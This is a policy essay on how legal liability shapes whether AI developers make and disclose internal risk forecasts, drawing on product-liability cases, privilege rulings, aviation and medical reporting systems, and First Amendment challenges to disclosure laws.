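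Carmakers have some reason to fear being punished for analyzing risks. In 1973, an engineer estimated for General Motors that preventing every fire caused by leaking fuel would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He valued each life at $200,000. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM after a fire badly burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said the company could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 per car. The economist Kip Viscusi wrote in *Corporate risk analysis* that the award arose partly because GM had analyzed the risk.

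The trial judge cut the jury's award to about $1.1 billion. In a similar case in 1997, a jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents more per vehicle, but an appeals court overturned the award.

The jurors in these cases may have objected to the low value the companies put on a life, not to the companies' having studied the risk. Viscusi tested this by asking 489 jury-eligible people to consider a fictional car accident. In each version described below, the carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million per life. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and how much.

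In a follow-up with 206 people, Viscusi (2002) tested other ways of presenting the company's analysis. The results below are from *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015), which summarizes both experiments.

| What the carmaker did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
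| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that the designers did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The carmaker that valued a life at $3 million was right, by the regulators' method, to reject a change that cost $4 million per life saved. It still received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more about safety.

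The experiments suggest that analyzing a risk can increase a company's penalty, but they don't show that ignorance protects it from one. Most participants wanted to punish the carmaker that had done no analysis. That company wasn't completely ignorant. It had thought there "might be some risk" but didn't expect it to be significant.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts Viscusi's findings but warns that such experiments can't measure how large a bias is in real trials. MacCoun also suggests that jurors may simply have different values from risk analysts. A more careful calculation won't persuade jurors who think it is wrong to trade lives for money.

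Jurors might be less offended by an AI forecast that gives a 40% chance that safeguards will be late than by GM's $2.20 estimate, because the forecast doesn't put a price on anyone's life. They would probably react more strongly to a memo that compared the cost of delaying a model with the expected cost of the deaths the model might cause.

A judge may also decide the case without a jury, as in civil penalty suits under California's Unfair Competition Law. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges were less prone than jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk. MacCoun is less optimistic, noting that other studies have found hindsight bias in professional judges too. People with this bias overestimate how predictable an accident was once they know it happened.

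After decades of such lawsuits, GM discouraged its staff from writing frankly about danger. A company memo listed words to avoid, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "catastrophic" and "apocalyptic". The memo became public in 2014, when regulators fined GM for failing to report faulty ignition switches that the company linked to 13 deaths. GM officials had classified the fault as a "convenience" issue.

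Viscusi found no systematic study of the ignition switch's risks in the 315-page report that GM commissioned on the switch's failure. He thinks fear of lawsuits helped create a culture of not doing such studies, but acknowledges that nobody has established the causal link.

### When lawyers control the report

A company that wants to study a risk without creating evidence against itself may ask its lawyers to commission the work. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those with experts the lawyers hire to help them give it. A related rule, work-product protection, covers documents prepared because the company reasonably expects a lawsuit. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a court can override work-product protection if the other side badly needs the information and can't reasonably get it elsewhere.

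The bank Capital One tried to use these protections after hackers stole the data of about 100 million of its customers in 2019. Its law firm arranged and directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant. Mandiant reported to the lawyers, who shared the report with the board and some of the bank's technical staff.

In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach to customers who were suing. The bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. It had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and its technical staff had received the report, so the court concluded that the report's main purpose was business.

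Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, about how companies respond to cyberattacks. They found that the Capital One ruling made many lawyers more cautious. Lawyers hired investigators who had never worked for the company and let fewer employees see the findings. Increasingly, they told investigators not to write a final report, so the staff responsible for preventing another attack might never receive a full written account of what went wrong. Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements.

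These interviews are good evidence that the practices exist, but not of how common they are. Lawyers are involved in many investigations. Schwarcz and colleagues cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which said that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

An internal risk forecast is more like the security work a company does before an attack. The researchers found only limited evidence that confidentiality concerns significantly affect this work. The law is also clearer here, because companies usually can't keep such work out of a lawsuit. Since an AI developer can't rely on privilege, it might write less down, but the interviews only weakly support this prediction.

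A developer that uses a forecast to schedule its safeguards would probably struggle to claim legal privilege for it, even if a lawyer was copied on the email. A separate estimate of the company's legal exposure, commissioned by a lawyer, would have a better chance of protection. But sharing that estimate with outside evaluators could forfeit the privilege, and keeping it within the legal team would prevent engineers from using it.

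Attorney-client privilege has an exception for advice that helps a client commit fraud. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia applied it to some of Meta's communications with its lawyers, in the District's lawsuit over harm to young users. Williams found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove parts of their work on teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta said the discussions were routine legal ones and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it shows that involving a lawyer can make a company's handling of research look worse.

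Public criticism can discourage research too. In September 2021, a day after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Instagram's internal studies of teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg emailed other Meta executives that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. He wrote that Apple seemed to do little of this research and got less criticism. The email, which became public through New Mexico's lawsuit, does not show that Meta stopped the research.

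### What AI developers have done

No public document appears to show a frontier AI developer canceling or rewriting a risk forecast because of legal advice. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such advice would normally be privileged.

Developers' public descriptions of risk are easier to document than the forecasts they make internally. Anthropic's February risk report used ratings such as "very low", but outsiders don't know whether its staff had produced numbers behind them. Lawyers have a reason to prefer adjectives, which are harder to disprove than percentages, but the company's methods may have been too rough to support percentages anyway.

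Developers publish precise numbers for things they can measure, such as the share of dangerous requests that OpenAI's Astra refused. This supports the explanation that their forecasting methods are weak. But Astra's refusal rate was much better than its predecessor's, so companies may be more willing to publish flattering numbers.

Developers have also changed their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made a larger revision in February 2026.

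These changes reduced the chance that an internal forecast would contradict a public promise. The February revision also came a month after California began to prohibit developers from misleading people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The timing alone doesn't show that legal risk was a reason for the revision. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with that law, and it attributed the revision mainly to the problem of acting without its competitors.

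There is some evidence that companies have limited what their researchers publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish papers and imposed a six-month delay on some generative AI research. The main reported reason was competition. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

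In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous research and advocating for the company. The dispute concerned research on AI's economic effects, not catastrophic risk. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. None of these accounts attributes the dispute to fear of lawsuits.

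Jacob Coxon claims that senior people at AI companies express more fear in private than in the press. This is also ambiguous evidence about the effect of legal exposure. They may avoid writing down their fears because a court could later read them, or they may just speak more freely to colleagues than to reporters, as people often do.

Other evidence suggests developers still make forecasts and sometimes publish them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023), OpenAI said it would forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safety measures. OpenAI's August notice about Astra and Anthropic's November disclosure to investors are more recent examples.

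Anthropic's threshold for automated research could itself discourage forecasts, because an expectation is enough to meet it. Staff who want to avoid the resulting obligations have a reason to delay forming that expectation. Anthropic's disclosure to investors suggests that this incentive didn't stop it from making estimates, but doesn't show when staff first made them.

Internal documents could help show whether a developer describes risks in words rather than numbers because of legal fears or weak methods. If its forecasters had never been able to agree on a number, using words would be understandable. If executives regularly relied on a number and lawyers removed it from documents, the legal explanation would be much stronger. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might uncover such documents, although the company could claim privilege over the lawyers' comments.

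### Reasons to forecast anyway

A developer's own staff need forecasts because building safeguards takes time, and a company that discovers a shortfall just before releasing a model may have to delay the release. In the first example, suppose that early warning saved the developer an average of $4 million in delays. Forecasting would then have a net cost of $3 million and would be worthwhile if the probability of a court finding the danger knowable exceeded 0.3, down from 0.7.

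That probability may also rise as outside researchers publish more about dangerous capabilities. A developer would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable if independent testers had already shown that similar models could carry it out.

Directors have their own reason to want forecasts on record. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed such a claim against Boeing's directors, whom shareholders accused of having no board-level system for monitoring airplane safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

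These claims are hard to win, but they give boards a reason to ask for risk assessments and to keep evidence of having considered them. In a July 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Patrick Meson notes that directors defend against such claims with minutes and charters. A record also shows any warnings the directors ignored, so it helps them only if they responded sensibly.

Insurers can reward companies that study their risks. Kierans and colleagues describe research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that thorough records of good governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They contrast this with research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

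The comparison with nuclear power may be too optimistic, because AI insurance is much less developed. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An insurer that won't cover a risk has no reason to charge a company less for forecasting it well.

Business customers may also prefer a developer that tells them about problems, particularly if they give its models access to their systems. The best evidence that candor can reduce legal costs comes from medicine. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of new claims had fallen from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and that legal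 costs had fallen too.

The researchers couldn't be sure that the program caused the decline, since malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. A hospital usually tells one patient about an error that has already happened, whereas a developer that published a worrying forecast would tell every customer, competitor and potential plaintiff about something that might never happen.

Ignoring a danger can be expensive even for a company that avoids writing about it. GM estimated in 2007 that recalling the cars with faulty ignition switches would cost about $100 million. It waited until 2014, when its recalls, including those for other defects, cost $4.1 billion. But different executives were in charge by then, and a manager who expects to leave before the company has to pay may still prefer not to know about a danger.

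### Lab A's next forecast

Lab A already has its 40% forecast, and its lawyers worry about how the document would look in court. If Lab A expects a lawsuit, it can't safely delete the forecast, because courts can punish a company for destroying evidence. But it still has to decide what to ask its forecasters next time.

Lab A could disband its forecasting team, but a plaintiff would then ask why it did so after receiving bad news. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Lab A could argue that 40% isn't a high probability, so the doctrine might not apply. But disbanding the team would still look bad to a jury.

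Lab A could instead ask for a rating such as "moderate". That would be harder to compare with the promise on its website, but also less useful. In the earlier example, a $50 million delay was worthwhile if the risk was 40% but not if it was 5%. If executives can't tell which of these "moderate" means, they can't use the forecast to decide whether to wait.

If Lab A sent the forecast only to its lawyers, the executives who write to investors might not see it, which could make it harder to prove that they intended to mislead anyone. The engineers who decide how securely to isolate the model during training wouldn't see it either. This may be the most tempting of the three changes, because Lab A could truthfully say that it had never stopped forecasting.

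## What rules would get forecasts both made and disclosed?

Confidential reporting to a regulator is probably the most promising way to get AI developers to both write honest forecasts and disclose them, though no single rule is likely to achieve both. The law would protect honest mistakes but not the test results behind a forecast. Protecting forecasts from lawsuits gives developers less reason to avoid making them, but the people developers harm may never see the forecasts. A requirement to publish forecasts gives developers a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Compulsory predictions may also be unconstitutional, as a federal appeals court suggested in a November 2026 ruling on climate risk.

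### Comparing the designs

Suppose a forecast costs a developer $1 million to make and saves it $4 million by revealing problems early. But plaintiffs could use the forecast in court, at an expected cost to the developer of $5 million. The developer would then lose $2 million on average by forecasting, so it wouldn't forecast.

A rule that removed half the legal cost would change this, because the developer would gain 4 − 1 − 2.5 = $0.5 million. So the law may not need to offer complete immunity. A duty to forecast could also work, but only if the developer expected to pay more than $2 million for ignoring it. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

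| Design | Effect on making forecasts | Effect on disclosing them | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory forecasts | Strong, but companies may keep them vague | None unless the law also requires disclosure | May violate free speech |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Depends on whether the regulator can punish the company for what it reports | The regulator learns of the danger | The public may not |
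| Safe harbor for good-faith forecasts | Makes honest errors cheaper | Companies publish more, but choose what to publish | Can protect misleading forecasts |
| Privilege for self-critical analysis | Removes much of the legal risk | None, or negative | Victims lose evidence |
| Independent audits | Auditors can ask why a forecast is missing | Auditors can expose contradictions | Auditors may favor whoever pays them |
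| Liability that doesn't depend on knowledge | Ignorance stops being a defense | None | Developers may be unable to pay |

### What a safe harbor did for company forecasts

The best evidence on safe harbors comes from the 1995 law that protects companies' forward-looking statements. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the law passed, more of these companies published sales or earnings forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of lawsuits, which suggests that the safe harbor was partly responsible. The researchers did not find that the forecasts had become less accurate.

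The study is only somewhat encouraging for AI. Companies already forecast their sales to run their businesses, so it shows that the safe harbor led them to publish more forecasts, not to make more. Investors also want earnings forecasts and can check them within months, whereas few would reward a developer for announcing a 40% chance that its safeguards will be late.

An AI safe harbor would also need different terms from the 1995 law, which excludes private companies and can protect even a forecast the speaker does not believe. Congress could limit protection to forecasts the developer honestly believed. But plaintiffs would then seek internal documents showing what the developer believed, which would bring back some of the legal risk the safe harbor was meant to remove.

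### Reporting in confidence

In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes what it learns. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report their mistakes when they have some protection. The number of crashes the reports prevented is harder to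 estimate, because planes and training improved over the same period.

Such a system could be less effective for AI developers than for pilots. A developer's forecast can reveal its commercial plans, whereas a pilot's report describes something that has already happened. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name might not conceal its identity.

Another aviation program shows how confidential reporting can go wrong. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines if they disclose and fix their own violations. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the agency that 46 of its planes had missed required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest kept flying the planes for several days, on more than 1,400 flights. Six of the planes had cracks. The public learned of this a year later, after FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. Southwest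 eventually paid $7.5 million.

A law on AI forecasts could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to act on what it receives. If Lab A reported its 40% forecast, for example, the regulator might have 30 days to decide whether to warn hospitals. It could warn them without publishing the number.

### Privileges and the people they exclude

A privilege for self-critical analysis would let a company keep candid reviews of its own safety out of lawsuits. A federal court in Washington, D.C. recognized one in 1970 for hospital staff meetings, but many courts have since been skeptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his employer's safety meetings. The Ninth Circuit held that no such privilege covered routine safety reviews, explaining that companies already have good reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits. A developer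 that wants this protection would probably need a new statute.

Congress created a privilege for medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports of errors to certified patient safety organizations, which analyze them and suggest improvements. Patients who sue generally can't obtain these reports, but they can still get their medical records. In 2019, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those hospitals, 80% said the organization's feedback had helped prevent harm, though their opinion is weak evidence that patients became safer.

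The privilege can also keep evidence from injured patients. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to records of medical errors. When the family of a woman with a severe brain injury asked for a hospital's incident reports, the hospital argued that the federal act protected some of them. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), partly because state law already required hospitals to keep such records. A family in a state without similar laws might never see those records.

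For AI, test results and activity logs could serve as the equivalent of the medical record. A statute could protect Lab A's 40% estimate but let a hospital that sues see the tests behind it. Those tests would often be enough to show what the model could do. They would be much less useful if the hospital claimed that executives had read the forecast and gone ahead anyway, because the best evidence of wrongdoing would then be the protected forecast itself. Judges could lift the privilege in such cases, but companies would then be less able to predict which documents would stay protected.

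A privilege would harm victims less if developers were liable regardless of what they knew, because victims could prove their main claim without the forecast. They might still need it to win punitive damages or prove deception. Because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they still could, though courts would have to estimate that risk after the accident.

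### Getting honest numbers

A law can require a forecast, but a company that expects trouble can submit an optimistic one. One solution is to score forecasts after the outcome is known. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

If Lab A believes the chance is 40% and reports 40%, its expected score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If it reports 5%, its expected score is 0.4 × 0.95² + 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.36. Honest reporting therefore gives the better (lower) score on average. But on a single forecast, Lab A has a 60% chance of scoring better by reporting 5%, so a regulator would need dozens of forecasts to detect a habit of understating risk. A forecast can also change the outcome. If a regulator makes Lab A wait because of the 40% forecast, the safeguards may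 be ready in time, and the forecast will then look mistaken.

Auditors could check for dishonesty more directly by looking for a gloomier estimate that the company did not submit. How auditors are paid affects how honest they are. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that pollution was within the legal limit, and the plants polluted less.

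The experiment suggests that paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would be safer than Illinois's rule, which lets AI developers pay their own auditors. Even then, an auditor can't remeasure a 40% chance the way they can remeasure pollution from a chimney. They can only check how the forecasters reached the number and whether executives used the same one.

### Proposals for AI

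*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs. Developers would also share safety incidents, near misses and risk assessments with independent experts and each other, and only companies that contributed would receive other companies' reports. The proposal includes penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting.

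Kolt and colleagues recognize that a duty to disclose safety tests could discourage rigorous testing. They suggest a safe harbor from liability "arising from participation". This could mean that nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, or that nobody can use the report as evidence, which would be much worse for victims. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from either reading.

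In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose using securities filings instead. They want the SEC to add AI incidents to Form 8-K, on which public companies announce important events within four business days, and to require a section on AI risks and governance in annual reports. They modeled the proposal on a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks. The 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings they collected from 1,741 companies almost exclusively concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships and financial results.

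An incident report comes too late to disclose a forecast, so the annual section would matter more for Lab A. But Strauss and colleagues want companies to report material effects on their business, not abstract capabilities. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), Strauss and O'Reilly argue that the risk of runaway superintelligence doesn't belong in corporate filings. The distinction between business effects and capabilities has looked less convincing since Anthropic went public. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-driven progress, a forecast about capabilities that could transform its business.

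Strauss and colleagues would also make it harder for large companies to stay private. Companies used to have to start filing public reports once they had 500 shareholders. A 2012 law raised that threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. Reversing those changes might force OpenAI to file reports even if it never sells shares to the public. The SEC's current chair thinks existing rules already cover AI, so he seems unlikely to support the new filing requirements.

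In October 2026, Chakravorti proposed that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to people other than its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Under the proposal, Anthropic would explain, for example, who checks AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti draws on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled.

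Many of his examples are harms that have already happened, and some have little to do with Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people. The statement would reveal forecasts only if it were required to include them. It would also create legal risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and the nonprofits suing five AI companies have already used the companies' warnings this way. Without some protection, Anthropic's lawyers would probably make the statement as cautious as possible.

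### Can the government require a prediction?

A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak, so the First Amendment applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use, including strict and intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what someone says, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary.

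The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could make him disclose the possible costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to its interest and don't impose an undue burden.

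The Ninth Circuit has made this test harder to use. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and plan how to reduce the risk, because the requirement made businesses give opinions about harmful content. The court applied the First Amendment even though the reports would have gone to the attorney general on request and stayed confidential. So California can't assume that confidentiality will protect SB 53's summaries from a challenge, though it could argue that assessing whether a model can hack a network is different from judging what children should read.

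On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two climate laws that business groups had challenged. One of them, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report publicly on their climate-related financial risks every two years. It would cover about 2,675 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The court held that SB 261 probably fails strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges objected to making companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and assess how climate change should influence their strategy.

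By contrast, the court let California use the other law, SB 253, to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the companies themselves. But it held that the state probably couldn't make them report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court thought such reports concerned "diffuse third-party conduct" too remote from the companies' own business.

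The divided panel decided only whether to block the laws while the case continues. The district court has not yet decided whether they are constitutional, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still review the panel's ruling.

The Ninth Circuit is also considering a challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish training-data summaries covering 12 topics. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the summaries could help people compare AI models. At the appeal hearing on November 18, a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force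 AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and AB 2013 remains in force.

A narrow ruling for xAI might affect only AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad one could endanger SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, although a lawyer who helped file a brief supporting California expects the state to win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes another supporting brief, argues for a relaxed test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products. Even a victory for California might not protect a law that requires forecasts, because AB 2013 covers existing training data, which a company can describe without predicting anything.

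### Is a probability a fact?

If Lab A's forecasters wrote down 40% in March and executives used that figure to plan security, a law requiring the lab to report this would resemble the emissions rule that survived, because the lab would be reporting a fact. But a law requiring the lab to produce a probability would compel a judgment about the future, which is closer to what SB 261 did.

A law that covers only existing forecasts is more likely to be upheld in court, but it gives Lab A a reason not to make the next one. Requiring labs to make new forecasts would remove that reason but may be unconstitutional.

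A law that required forecasts of capabilities and safeguards would probably be easier to defend than one that required forecasts of deaths. Whether Lab A's next model will be able to break into networks concerns Lab A's own product. The chance that criminals will use the model to kill 50 people also depends on what strangers do, as did the supply-chain emissions that the court thought too remote. The law could also let companies explain their doubts, and it could avoid asking them what AI ought to mean for society. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to connect disclosures to products.

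California could argue that financial regulators already require predictions, since the SEC makes management assess uncertainties that may affect a company's results. Developers would reply that those assessments help investors value a security, while a forecast of catastrophe addresses a public controversy. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives the developers some support.

Voluntary reporting may be the constitutionally safest option. The court suggested encouraging voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to SB 261. A state could offer a safe harbor only to developers that file regular forecasts, and let each company choose whether to file. But the developers with the most worrying forecasts might choose not to.

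### Will Congress override the states?

Congress could override the state laws before the courts decide whether they are constitutional. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including those that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these efforts depend on the courts or Congress.

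In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Congress had not enacted such a ban by early December 2026.

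A ban worded like the draft's could block SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. It might not affect general laws on deception or negligence, because they don't target AI development, though companies would probably dispute which laws the ban covers.

One federal report could be better than three state ones, especially if it went to an agency with the expertise to understand a cyber forecast and the authority to warn likely targets. But the First Amendment also limits Congress, so a federal duty to forecast would face the same objections as a state one. If Congress blocked the state laws and the courts then struck down the federal duty, developers might no longer have to report even the assessments they already make.
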